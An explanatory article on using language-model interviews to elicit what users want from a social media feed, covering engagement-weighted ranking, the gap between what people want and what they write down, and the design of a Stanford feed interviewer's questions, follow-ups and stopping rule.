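# Interviewing users to specify what a recommender should optimise

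## How a recommender ranks, and why users find it hard to say what they want

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as posts in a social media feed, films on a streaming service or articles in a news app. Most recommenders order items by predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. The system estimates how likely the person is to engage with each item in these ways and places the items with the highest estimates at the top.

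Another way is to ask people what they want the ranking to achieve. In an elicitation interview, a system questions a person about a feed, adapts its questions to the answers, and turns the answers into a specification, a written statement of what the ranking should favour, tolerate and exclude. Language models (AI systems that read and write text) made this practical, because the same kind of model can conduct the interview and then score posts against the specification. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer built at Stanford University for Bluesky, a social network that lets users make their own feeds.

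### Retrieval and ranking

A large service has too many items to examine each one closely every time someone opens the app, so recommenders work in two steps. Retrieval picks a manageable set of candidates, then ranking scores them and puts them in order.

In the code that X (formerly Twitter) has published, retrieval narrows millions of posts to thousands, according to *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, from the programming newsletter codepointer. Some of these candidates come from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. X (2026) describes the ranking model as a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, adapted from the AI company xAI's Grok-1. A blog post on the same code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, reports that the system selects 50 posts and shows 35. Checks after the ranking remove some posts, and the surplus prevents gaps in the feed.

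A recommender cannot rank a post it did not retrieve. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for steering recommendations with typed requests, argues that systems that only reorder an existing feed cannot give people what they asked for if the initial pool of posts is too narrow.

The usual score is a weighted sum, which Carroll and colleagues write as

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

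Here u is the user, i is the item, and k indexes the signals. Each fₖ is a signal, typically the predicted probability that the user will do a particular thing with the item, such as like it or comment on it. The weight wₖ sets how much signal k counts. Some signals don't depend on the user, such as the likelihood that an item breaks the platform's content rules. Weights can be negative, so that a predicted bad reaction lowers an item's score.

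Actual weights have occasionally become public. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports figures that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in a file accompanying Twitter's 2023 code release. Taken at face value, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much. In August 2026 X published the weights it was using at the time. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it.

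To take an example with invented probabilities, suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking a joke, a 2% chance of retweeting it and a 0.1% chance of replying. With the 2023 weights, and leaving out the term for answered replies, the joke scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.001, or 0.147. The same reader has only a 2% chance of liking a provocative post and a 0.5% chance of retweeting it, but a 2% chance of replying, because people want to argue with it. That post scores 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.54, or 0.555, so it ranks far above the joke although the reader is ten times less likely to like it.

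Platforms typically choose the weights by A/B tests, in which they give different groups of users different versions and compare the results. The weights are the objective in the sense that they determine what the system optimises, however accurate its predictions are. If engineers made every fₖ perfectly accurate, the system would still optimise the same weighted sum, only more effectively.

Anything missing from the sum therefore has, in effect, a weight of zero, and the system will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something that does count. The sum in the example doesn't include whether the argument left the reader better informed or merely angry, so the ranking is the same either way. A feed can encourage anger even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Popowski and colleagues note that feeds optimised for engagement often do so for this sort of reason.

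An objective that a user writes in ordinary words can have the same kind of omission. If someone asks for funny posts but forgets to exclude cruel ones, the system may recommend cruel jokes.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A person's revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want, while their stated preferences are what they say they want. The weighted sum mostly uses revealed preferences. Carroll and colleagues write that platforms also include some data from surveys and user controls, but that there are too few of these responses to contribute much to the sum.

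Clicks and stated preferences each miss part of what a person wants. Someone may want long, thoughtful history videos but never have watched one, so their clicks won't show it. People also put only a small part of what they want into words, and a system has to infer the rest from what they do. They may also say what they would like to be true of themselves. Most designs therefore use both kinds of evidence, for example by adding the stated preference as one more term in the sum used for ranking.

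People rarely use the controls that let them state preferences, such as the "See less often" button. This is weak evidence that they are content with what they get, because research that Carroll and colleagues cite finds that these controls often have little effect.

### A standing rule or a single choice

According to *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2021), the idea of software that asks people questions before recommending something dates from the late 1970s, when the computer scientist Elaine Rich envisioned a computerised librarian that would ask readers about their personality and tastes and then suggest books. The survey defines a conversational recommender as software that helps users with "recommendation-related goals through a multi-turn dialogue". Most such systems help a person make a single, immediate choice.

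*A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2004) describes the Adaptive Place Advisor, an early working system that finds restaurants. In the paper's example conversation, a person asks where to eat tonight and, when asked about the type of food, settles on somewhere cheap and Indian. The program then asks about parking, and the person does not mind as long as the place is in Palo Alto. No restaurant fits, so the program offers to drop the price limit. The person switches to Chinese instead, turns down the first suggestion and accepts the second. Most of the questions eliminate restaurants, and the program suggests a particular one only when at most a few are left.

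The Place Advisor remembers things between conversations, and after several it may stop asking about parking. But it learns this from how people talk while looking for dinner, rather than from rules they deliberately give it.

An interview about dinner settles one meal, whereas an interview about a feed produces a standing rule. Carroll and colleagues give the examples of a request never to recommend war movies and a request to keep political content away after 8pm. Such a rule will sort thousands of posts, most of which nobody has written yet. A careless answer can therefore make the feed worse every day until the person notices and works out which sentence caused the problem.

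Thompson and colleagues remark that users often cannot express their preferences clearly until they know more about the domain. People searching for a restaurant learn quickly, since the program can list the available cuisines or report that nothing matches, but someone describing a feed on a blank page learns nothing until the feed appears.

### The articulation gap

Tools for building custom feeds have existed for some time. On Bluesky, Skyfeed and Graze let users assemble a feed from parts such as topics, keywords, authors and emotional signals, and tens of thousands of these feeds are public. Popowski and colleagues ask why custom feeds have not spread further, even though users have long complained about engagement ranking. They attribute this to an articulation gap, the difference between what a person would want from a feed and what they manage to write down unaided.

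When people describe the feed they want, they leave out decisions they have never considered. These include whether a news feed should favour posts with an objective framing, how much sarcasm is welcome in a feed of light humour, and how much work from neighbouring fields, if any, a feed for keeping up with research should include. When a description leaves such questions unanswered, the feed comes out too noisy to use.

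Popowski and colleagues explain this with two findings from psychology. The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step. "Informative news" feels like a complete instruction to the person who writes it until somebody asks whether a well-sourced but alarming opinion piece qualifies. The planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described, is the tendency to plan for the case where everything goes well. A person imagining a future feed pictures the good posts but not the bad ones that would also match the description, so they write no rule to exclude the bad ones.

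A third cause is fixation. Designers who have seen one kind of solution find it hard to imagine others, and users of social media have seen one kind of feed. They mostly think that feeds work by engagement, topics, and filtering out keywords or toxic material, so they write descriptions for that kind of system. They name broad topics, leave out what they would want removed, and pay little attention to the qualities that decide whether they enjoy a post, such as its tone.

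All three explanations are plausible, though they come from other settings. The illusion of explanatory depth concerns explaining how things work, and the planning fallacy is best known from people's estimates of how long a job will take. It is reasonable to guess that the three also explain why people find it hard to say what they want. There is more direct support for the claim that people leave out much of what matters to them.

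### How many of their own objectives people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured this with business students and decisions the students had good reason to care about. In three studies with much the same procedure, participants first listed every objective that mattered to them in the decision. They then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about thirty, and matched their own entries to the ticked ones. A ticked objective with no match was one they recognised as relevant but had not listed.

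| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choice of MBA programme, already made | Choice of MBA programme, already made | Choice of summer internship, still open |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Relevant objectives they had produced (average) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they only recognised (average) | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
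| Failed to produce their most important objective | 10% | 35% | not ranked |
| Failed to produce at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not ranked |

People produced a little under half of what they went on to call relevant. (Only in the first study was the number they missed reliably larger than the number they produced, so "about half" is the safe reading.)

Participants considered the objectives they had missed nearly as important as the ones they had produced themselves. In the second study they ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they would be less able to recall which had been their own ideas. The recognised objectives had an average rank of 5.8 and the self-produced ones 5.1, where 1 is the most important. In the third study participants rated importance from 1 to 9, and recognised objectives averaged 6.8 and self-produced ones 7.4. An ordinary objective that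 Bond and colleagues had added for comparison got 4.7.

The gap remained even when participants had time to think. In the third study, they had a week to draw up their lists, received a reminder halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people. They were interviewing for internships at the time.

If participants had left objectives out through laziness, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new objectives afterwards, but in the first study they did not. The matching was also generous, which made the original lists look more complete than they were. One participant, for example, counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same objective as making good networking contacts. A harder objection is that a list of suggestions can make an objective seem important to someone who had never held it. Bond and colleagues reply that people who ticked boxes to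 look thorough are unlikely to have rated those items so highly. That is evidence against padding, but it does not show that people held the objectives before they saw the list.

They also describe a case from business. In 1995 Keeney, one of the three, began helping the disk-drive maker Seagate Technology set out the objectives of its new software company. He interviewed 12 executives separately for about an hour each, and asked about any area they had only touched on, such as customers or shareholders. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the group agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. Keeney was a skilled interviewer and the executives were motivated, so interviewing people does not by itself ensure that they name most of what they want.

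Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested several ways of prompting people to list their objectives. They argue that people leave out objectives because they consider too narrow a range and don't think deeply enough within it. Giving people the names of categories increased the number of objectives they listed without lowering the quality, as did warning them that they had missed important ones and challenging them to do better. Showing them sample objectives, or challenging them without the warning, helped less.

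None of this research involved feeds. Choosing a business school matters more than choosing what to read, and it probably involves more objectives. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that the 2008 studies did not test whether incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. However, omissions are harder to correct when a ranking system uses the list than when its author does, because the author can still notice what is missing. A student who forgot to write down "location", for example, can still notice when the offer arrives that the school is in the wrong city.

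People also write down clear rules that don't match their own judgements. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model questions a user to learn a task. For comparison, some participants just wrote a short paragraph. One task was to specify which email addresses a piece of software should accept. A participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later, looking at actual addresses, accepted one that ended in .edu. On this task, a language model that had read people's paragraphs predicted their judgements slightly worse than a model that had no information about them, though Li and colleagues say this may be noise.

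Sometimes a user knows exactly what they mean, but their words don't convey it. Another example is a person who enjoys articles about tennis, who may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve.

### The reference interview

Librarians met this problem long before anyone had a feed. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, an article from 1968, describes four levels through which a question passes on its way to the reference desk:

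- The visceral need is the actual need, which may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction that the person cannot put into words.
- The conscious need is a description in the person's head, probably ambiguous and rambling.
- The formalised need is a clear statement of the question.
- The compromised need is the question as the person presents it to the library, recast to suit what they think the files can deliver.

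The fourth level matters most here, because people trim their request to fit the system they believe they are talking to before they say anything. The same thing seems to happen with feeds when users fixate on topics and keywords. Someone who finds that the news makes them anxious will type "no politics", because a filter can do that.

In a reference interview, the librarian works back from the compromised need to the formalised one, and if possible to the conscious one, before searching. Taylor recorded 60- to 90-minute conversations with librarians and information specialists and identified five kinds of information they try to obtain: the subject, the person's motive, the person's background, how the question relates to the way the files are organised, and what sort of answer the person would accept.

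Taylor considers the motive probably the most important thing to learn about a request. People who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it, and the explanation may change the whole inquiry. A request for an address in a directory turned into a search on moulds. Someone who wanted to check whether a certain place existed turned out to need information on rat repellents. The Stanford feed interview also begins with the user's purpose.

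One of the librarians had no faith in asking people to write down their questions: "You get no feedback with writing." In conversation, the librarian can do a quick search and ask whether the results are the kind of thing the person meant. Knowledge of the subject also matters. A librarian with practical experience of radio engineering could get from "contact terminals" to the exact type of connector in a few exchanges by naming the possibilities one after another. In a feed interview, the language model has to supply that knowledge from what it has learned about the posts people write.

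Taylor relies on practitioners' experience as evidence. He says that no quantitative data on these negotiations existed and presents the four levels as convenient points on a continuum.

The comparison with feeds is also imperfect because people often open a feed for entertainment, where success is harder to judge. Someone who goes to a reference desk has a task and will soon know whether the answer helped. Popowski and colleagues expect feed users to stray further from their first request as the questions go on.

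## The stages of the interview and the questions in each

The Stanford feed interview begins with a description the user has already written, often only a sentence or two. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then asks questions in four stages, about the purpose of the feed, its topics, the qualities of a good post, and anything left out.

The model composes each interview question to suit the conversation so far. Popowski and colleagues gave it a short list of things to find out in each stage and a set of interviewing principles that applies throughout. After every answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model then decides whether the answers cover enough to move on.

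Social scientists sometimes give an AI interviewer less freedom. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, studied interviews with 41 university students about seeking academic help. They wrote all the main questions and allowed the model only to rephrase them and add follow-ups, because they wanted questions that a researcher could justify. A fixed list would be hard to write for feeds, since a question about sarcasm suits a comedy feed but makes little sense for one about clinical trials.

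### Purpose

In the opening stage, the model's questions cover what the user wants from the feed, such as information, inspiration or entertainment, and how focused the feed has to be to provide it. They also cover circumstances that matter to the feed and how the user wants, or doesn't want, to feel while reading. For a feed on medical research, one question was what "main job" a single post should do, and the suggested answers were alerts to new studies, summaries, critical commentary and practical clinical tips.

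Popowski and colleagues first ask what the feed should accomplish, because users arrive thinking about topics and this question makes them look at the feed differently. The answer also helps the model choose what to suggest later. For example, if someone reads about astronomy to unwind before bed, the model might suggest leaving out disputes over research funding, which a working astronomer might want to follow.

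Research on shopping offers some support for starting with purpose. Kostric, Balog and Radlinski (2021), in *Soliciting User Preferences in Conversational Recommender Systems via Usage-related Questions*, point out that people who are new to a type of product struggle with questions about its attributes but can easily say what they will use it for. Someone who knows nothing about bicycle gears can still say that they want a bicycle for riding to work. Feed users may be in a similar position, because they know social media well but most have never had to describe a feed. Popowski and colleagues compared their interview with written descriptions, not with an interview in a different order, so their experiment can't show whether starting with purpose helps.

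### Topics

In the next stage, the model establishes what the feed should cover. It asks which neighbouring topics to include, whether the user wants to prioritise certain subtopics or prefers variety and surprise, and which topics tend to come up alongside the main one but would distract or upset the user. For example, someone who wants to learn about science, especially astronomy, may not want posts about human biology.

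One question about a food feed listed kitchen gadgets, grocery deals, cooking failures, restaurant gossip, food history, and opinions on coffee, beer and wine as options. The right answer depends on why the person reads the feed. Restaurant gossip is little use to someone deciding what to cook tonight, but someone reading for fun may enjoy it.

### Qualities of a post

Two posts on the same topic can differ in tone, depth, accuracy and emotional effect. In this stage the model asks which of these qualities to favour and which would distress, distract or annoy the user. For example, it asked how sharp the snark should be, from playful teasing, through harsher jokes with mild profanity, to anything as long as it was funny. It also asked what to keep out of a medical feed, giving sensational claims, cherry-picked anecdotes and clickbait as examples.

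These questions come after the ones about topics because the topic determines which qualities are worth asking about. In their instructions, Popowski and colleagues give the examples of fact versus opinion for news and vocabulary level for science. These questions are also where an interview can add the most to a written description, which tends to leave out tone.

### Anything left out

The last stage has a one-sentence instruction for the model to make sure the user has no important information left to share. Users can also correct earlier answers before the model writes the specification. The stage has to come last because people can't tell what the interview missed until they have been through it.

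An invitation to add anything else probably recovers only part of what is missing, because it is milder than the challenges and warnings that Bond and colleagues tested. It works best for someone who already had a point in mind but was not asked a question that it answered.

### The interviewing principles

Popowski and colleagues gave the model seven principles, most of which prevent a particular way for an interview to go wrong.

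**The interviewer should ask one question at a time.** If a question has two parts, people often answer only one, and if they mark the answer as essential, it is unclear which part they mean. Guven and colleagues gave this rule to their human and AI interviewers, as established practice in qualitative research. It also appears in the instructions for a simple AI questioner in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a paper on learning how someone likes information presented.

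**The interview should ask questions that people can answer in a sentence or two.** A question that needs a paragraph brings back the difficulty of writing from scratch. The Stanford interviewer avoids this by suggesting answers, which participants often repeated or pasted in. The suggestions save effort but give the model some influence over what people ask for. The questioner in the *Cold-Start* paper goes further and offers fixed levels, such as brief, moderate or detailed.

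**Questions should cover only the text of a single post.** The Stanford system scores each post separately from its text, so it can't act on requests about pictures, authors or the balance of the whole feed. Users often asked for posts from friends and family, which it couldn't provide. The interviewing model doesn't always follow this rule. One question about a food feed offered "a balanced mix" as an answer, although the ranking couldn't produce one.

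**The interviewing model should suggest only what people commonly post on Bluesky or X.** Otherwise a user may agree to an attractive suggestion that hardly any post satisfies. Popowski and colleagues added this rule after some interviews in an earlier study of 102 participants produced descriptions that too few of the available posts matched. The model still can't see which posts are available, so it relies on general knowledge of what people write.

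**The interviewer suggests something broader when the user gets too specific.** The earlier interviewer was told to ask about niche subtopics. The revised one asks which subtopics to prioritise, "if any", and whether the user would prefer breadth. In the earlier study, one participant asked for positive posts that would help them grow and learn. The interview turned to fashion, and the final description focused on how high-fashion ateliers work. The participant preferred the feed made from their original request because it had more positive posts.

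**The interviewer should make clear that users need not have a preference.** People will answer questions about things they don't care about, and the system may then reject good posts because of those answers. Popowski and colleagues noticed that many of those who liked their interview feeds had been good at saying when a question did not interest them. After a user says this, the model should avoid asking similar questions. In the *Cold-Start* paper, the questioner omits from the user's profile anything the user has no strong preference about.

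**Each stage should have at most three questions, and ideally at least two.** That makes at most nine questions across the three main stages. The limit saves time and keeps the description from becoming too narrow, since each answer adds another condition for posts to meet.

People may be willing to answer more than this. Zou, Chen and Kanoulas (*Towards Question-based Recommender Systems*, 2020) collected 489 conversations between 21 crowd workers and a system that tried to find an item by asking questions. The workers answered an average of 15 questions per item, and 71.4% said they would answer between 10 and 20. But they typically needed only five seconds per question, and a question about the purpose of a feed takes longer.

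A language model in particular needs a set limit, because it doesn't get tired of asking questions. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, the AI interviewers asked more than twice as many questions as the human ones in about the same time. Only students talking to the AI skipped any questions, though with so few students this is weak evidence that they had had enough.

### Open questions, yes-or-no questions and examples

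An interviewer can ask about the same thing in several ways. Li and colleagues tried three in their experiments with GATE: open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, and examples that the language model makes up for the person to judge. The table applies each to sarcasm in a feed of light humour, using invented questions.

| Format | Question | What the answer reveals | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
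| Open-ended | What sort of humour do you enjoy, and what spoils it? | Broad tastes and the reasons for them, including points the interviewer would not have raised | The most thought and typing |
| Yes-or-no | Do you want sarcastic posts? | A general rule about one point | Very little, unless the honest answer is "it depends" |
| Generated example | Would you want a post that says "Wonderful, another meeting about meetings"? | A reaction to a concrete case, perhaps one the user had never considered, but not the reason for it | A moment for each example, but it may take many |

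Li and colleagues' transcripts show these differences in the task of specifying valid email addresses, where the model asked about special characters in all three ways. When it asked an open question about which characters to allow and where, one participant mentioned only a dot separating the parts of a name. When it asked another participant whether to allow characters such as the plus sign and the underscore, they accepted the underscore and ruled out the plus sign. A participant who saw the address "user.name+alias@example.co.uk" simply rejected it.

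The rejection is quick to give but hard to interpret. The participant may have objected to the plus sign, the dot, the country ending or the length. They then accepted an address with an underscore, a hyphen and numbers, which narrows down the possible reasons but doesn't identify one. The question about particular characters immediately produced a clear rule, but only because the model could already identify which characters might cause disagreement.

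People also say more than the question format requires if the system lets them. One participant, asked whether they enjoyed articles about politics, replied that they tried to avoid the subject but sometimes liked to read political articles. Yes-or-no buttons would not have recorded the second half of that answer. Participants generally found yes-or-no questions and examples less mentally demanding than writing a description.

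Most of the Stanford questions are open-ended but come with a few possible answers, so the user can choose one, change it or write something else.

Which format is easiest also depends on how clear the person's wishes are. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person spent up to 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling comments, writing keyword rules and writing instructions for a language model. Labelling was easiest for people who could recognise what they disliked but could not define it, and writing instructions was easiest for those with clear, general preferences. Keyword rules suited people who wanted to avoid a particular subject or event, such as a bombing that had affected them personally.

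Participants rated labelling as the least demanding and least frustrating method, but written instructions caught about 20 percentage points more of the comments they wanted removed, with no reliable difference in how many removals were correct. One participant with definite views wondered why they should go through hundreds of comments instead of saying what they wanted. Another wanted to remove calls to violence but found none to label. In that case, a language model can write an example to label.

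It can't so easily solve another problem that a participant raised. If every rejected comment happened to mention Texas, the system might learn to reject comments about Texas. So when an interviewer shows examples, it helps to ask people why they rejected the ones they did.

### When people prefer each kind of question

The Stanford interview asks about attributes (general features such as topic and tone) throughout. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) investigated whether people want such questions for the whole conversation or would at some point rather judge particular items.

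In one study, 328 people saw eight scripted conversations with a recommender and chose which reply they would prefer next. Some replies asked about attributes, such as the kind of film the person enjoys, and others presented particular items. The scenarios ranged from vague wishes to precise ones, and some took place after a recommendation had not suited the user. Participants mostly chose attribute questions when the wishes were vague. As the wishes became more concrete, they chose items more often, and in the later scenarios they preferred items to attribute questions.

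Participants also judged how far each kind of question would do on its own:

| | Attribute questions | Item questions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in all situations | 21% | 25% |
| Effective in most situations | 54% | 59% |
| Effective in only a few situations | 25% | 16% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that neither kind of question is sufficient. That is a fairly strong conclusion, given that three quarters of participants thought attribute questions effective in most or all situations. The figures fit a milder conclusion, that either kind usually works and combining them would cover more cases.

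The same pattern appeared in real dialogues. Xia and colleagues used a language model to find 3,437 turns in 999 existing conversations where a question about preferences might help. Human annotators confirmed 2,063 of these turns, choosing a question about attributes for 24%, one about items for 29%, and a mixture for 47%. Attribute questions were more common early on and item questions later, while mixtures were common throughout.

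The annotators agreed moderately well on which kind of question to ask (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether a question was needed at all (0.24). They preferred the new replies to the original ones about nine times in ten. However, they had just picked each new reply as the best of several, which biased the comparison in its favour.

Xia and colleagues then trained a recommender with separate modules for asking about preferences, recommending and general conversation. It put the right item in its top ten 31% of the time, compared with 27% for the best rival system. A version without the separate modules scored higher, at nearly 34%, but was worse at identifying which replies people preferred. The study therefore gives better evidence about which questions people like than about whether well-timed questions improve recommendations.

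The results support beginning a feed interview with general questions. They also suggest that the Stanford interview may end too soon, since its instructions don't call for showing the user any posts before building the feed. Popowski and colleagues themselves recommend that systems of this kind let people react to concrete examples before making any large commitment.

The later scenarios also involved clearer wishes, so the study can't separate the effect of how long a conversation has lasted from the effect of how much the person already knows about what they want. If clarity is what matters, some people will be ready for particular items from the first question.

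### Where a fixed order fails

Suppose someone has saved a dozen posts they loved and wants more like them, but doesn't know what the posts have in common or what the feed would be for. The interviewer asks what the feed is mainly for and suggests a few possibilities. The person picks "learning something new" because it sounds reasonable, and the model then offers topics and qualities suited to learning, though the person may have loved the posts because they were gentle and well written.

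*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes this kind of mistake with the example of a student looking for somewhere to live. The student wants a low rent, no furniture and a journey of under ten minutes to the university. The best compromise available is an unfurnished studio for 600 Swiss francs, five minutes away. But the program begins by asking whether the student wants a room, a studio or an apartment. The student doesn't mind, but thinks apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished, so answers "apartment". The program now favours an apartment 14 minutes away at the same rent, or even one seven minutes away for 800 francs.

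Here the apartment is a means objective, something a person asks for because they expect it to bring what they actually want. Asking about purpose first helps people who know their purpose avoid mistaking a means for it. For example, someone who says they want calm news is less likely to end up with a ban on all politics. But people who don't know their purpose can give a misleading answer when asked about it, as happened with the question about apartments.

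Viappiani and colleagues' solution is to show people examples to criticise, and to let them state preferences in any order and revise them as they go. Research interviewers also often start with specifics. Guven and colleagues' guide went from a concrete experience to feelings and then to general reflections, nearly the reverse of the Stanford order. A feed interview could do the same by asking about a post the person remembers enjoying, then what they liked about it, and then what they want from the feed.

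Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that their interview requires people to be somewhat aware of their needs. They suggest that a system could propose a need based on what someone does, then use the conversation to refine it. The saved posts would be a good place to start.

Beginning with examples also has a drawback. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people AI-generated software interfaces and asked what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes, so having something to react to helped. But some found it hard to imagine alternatives to a polished result, and one said that after seeing it they could think of nothing better. A feed interviewer that opens with a few well-chosen posts may get plenty of opinions about those posts but few about anything else.

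The best order probably varies from person to person. According to earlier research summarised in *RecQuest* (2025), a paper on estimating users' knowledge of a subject, knowledgeable people respond better to structured questions about attributes, and people who know less benefit more from guidance and examples. In a further study with 12 people, Kim and colleagues found that reactions to being asked differed more between people than between tasks. Three people then used the system for three days, and their preferences about how it should ask became more settled. If that holds more widely, an interviewer could remember which opening suited someone and reuse it the next time they make a feed.

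## Follow-up questions, and when to stop asking

A follow-up question responds to something the person has already said. Interviewers usually ask one because an answer was vague, left something out or didn't fit with an earlier answer. Some also follow up for other reasons. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) told their AI interviewer to look for answers that were unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or highly characteristic of the person, and to refer to the person's own words in its follow-up questions.

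Those last two triggers suit a feed interview less well than an interview meant to understand someone as a whole, because an emotional answer may reveal a lot about a person without changing which posts they want to see.

### Kinds of follow-up

The simplest follow-up asks for a missing detail, such as which place or which sport. Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026), in *SimInter*, wrote prompts for three others. SimInter simulates users so that researchers can test film recommenders without recruiting people. One language model interviews another, which plays a real person on the basis of that person's past conversations about films. After three open questions, the interviewer asks two more that look for the reasons behind the earlier answers. It picks something specific, such as a film title, a phrase the person repeated or a feeling they named, and asks one of the following:

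- what it is about the thing that works for them
- when a general preference does not hold
- what a word or phrase means to them concretely.

The table applies all four kinds to someone who has asked for "calm news", with invented questions and answers.

| Kind of follow-up | Question | Possible answer | Effect on the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying a vague term | Which places should the news cover? | Mostly Scotland | Posts about other places move down |
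| What appeals | What do you like about calm posts? | I can read them before bed | Polite but tiring arguments move down too |
| When the preference does not hold | Is there any news you would want even if it were alarming? | Flood warnings near me | The feed gains an exception |
| What a word means | What makes a post calm, for you? | It gives the facts without telling me to be angry | Grim news can stay if the wording is plain |

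Asking what a person likes about an item is useful because the answer also applies to items they never mentioned. One simulated user in SimInter liked *John Wick*. After the interview, the simulation requested an action thriller with relentless pacing and tight choreography from a recommender. Without the interview, it requested "intense action" and a good crime or thriller plot, which describes a large part of the genre.

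Asking about exceptions to a preference matters because people state preferences as general rules and a ranking system applies them literally. Some people volunteer the exceptions. In the earlier study by Popowski and colleagues, one participant welcomed comedy as long as it wasn't mean-spirited or bigoted. Someone else might have asked only for comedy, and the interviewer would have needed to ask about exceptions.

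Asking what a word means helps most with words of praise. Another participant in the same study wanted sports posts that were positive and exciting. The interviewer asked which positive themes they meant and suggested comeback stories, acts of sportsmanship and several others. The participant chose highlights and score updates, so a system that took "positive" to mean heart-warming would have made them a different feed. They later preferred the feed based on their answers because it had scores and clear information, while the other feed had more of other people's opinions.

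Shahabi and colleagues also tell the interviewer to use the person's own vocabulary, avoid abstractions, and never challenge or contradict the person. It should not bring up films, directors or genres that the person has not mentioned. This last rule limits the interviewer's influence, but it also prevents the interviewer from pointing out a subject the person has forgotten. Since people leave out so many of their own objectives, a feed interviewer needs to raise some subjects itself. It could do that in its main questions and keep to the person's words in the follow-ups.

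The rule against contradicting people makes conflicting answers awkward to handle. If someone asks for no politics and later asks for news about their local council, pointing out the inconsistency may embarrass them. An interviewer can get the same information by asking when political posts are all right, and the person will probably reply that they meant national politics.

Shahabi and colleagues tested whether the interviews made simulated users talk about films in more varied terms. They compared 100 interviewed simulated users with versions of the same users that had only statistics about past behaviour, such as favourite genres and how often the person accepted recommendations. The interviewed versions mentioned a wider range of aspects, such as pacing or choreography, in 81 of 100 cases. On average, their range was as wide as if they had mentioned about five aspects equally often, while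 the figure for the other versions was between two and three.

This is only weak support for follow-ups in real interviews. Both parties were language models, and the study compared an interview with no interview, so it can't isolate the effect of the two follow-up questions. The simulated interviewees also made things up. One claimed to have enjoyed the film *Blue Streak*, although the real person's conversation indicated that they had not seen it. Shahabi and colleagues therefore added a third model to check the answers for faults, including plausible reasons, unsupported by the person's history, for liking something. Asking why someone likes something invites that kind of answer.

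### The meaning of "my community"

One of the Stanford interviews shows how much a single clarification can help. A participant wrote that they wanted posts about current events and what was happening in their community. A ranking model can't act on the second part without the person's location, because a weather alert or a road closure anywhere in the country is news about somebody's community.

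The interviewer asked which city or region "my community" meant, and the participant answered Northeast Ohio. The specification then described a neutral, calm feed of current events in Northeast Ohio. It prioritised local updates on the weather, the economy, new businesses, road work and community events, and included state and national news only when it clearly affected the area.

The participant then compared this feed with the one made from their original description, without being told which was which. They found more relevant posts and less politics in the interview feed, and liked its local focus. They complained that the other feed had more irrelevant weather alerts.

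The participant could answer immediately because they knew where they lived and had not thought to write it down. This is the easiest part of the articulation gap to close. Finding out how much bad news they could tolerate would be harder, since they might never have considered it.

By asking for a city or region, the interviewer also assumed that "community" meant a place, when the person might have meant a church, a profession or other immigrants from the same country. Here the assumption was evidently right. When that assumption is less safe, an interviewer can ask what the word means to the person before asking for details.

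Popowski and colleagues chose this case to illustrate how the interview can succeed, and the participant's answers to other questions may also have contributed to the improvement. They describe a similar case, though, in which a participant had asked for live scores and analysis of "different sports". When the interviewer asked which ones, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. The participant disliked the feed made from their original description because most of it was about soccer.

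### How the Stanford interviewer decides to move on

An interviewer that follows up every vague answer will never finish, since people can always be more precise. Popowski and colleagues handle this with a separate check they call a reflection prompt. After each answer, the system gives GPT-5 the conversation so far and the goals of the current stage, and asks whether the conversation has met them. The model may reply only YES or NO. The interviewer keeps asking questions until the reply is YES, then moves on to the next stage.

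Under the instructions for this check, the model should count a question as answered only if the information is clear, complete and specific enough to need no further definition. It may piece the answer together from several replies. An explicit refusal to answer is also acceptable.

The model should also reply YES, even if the goals remain unmet, in any of these cases:

- The user has indicated that they want to move on.
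- The user repeatedly has no preference.
- The questions are becoming repetitive.
- The questions are becoming too specific.

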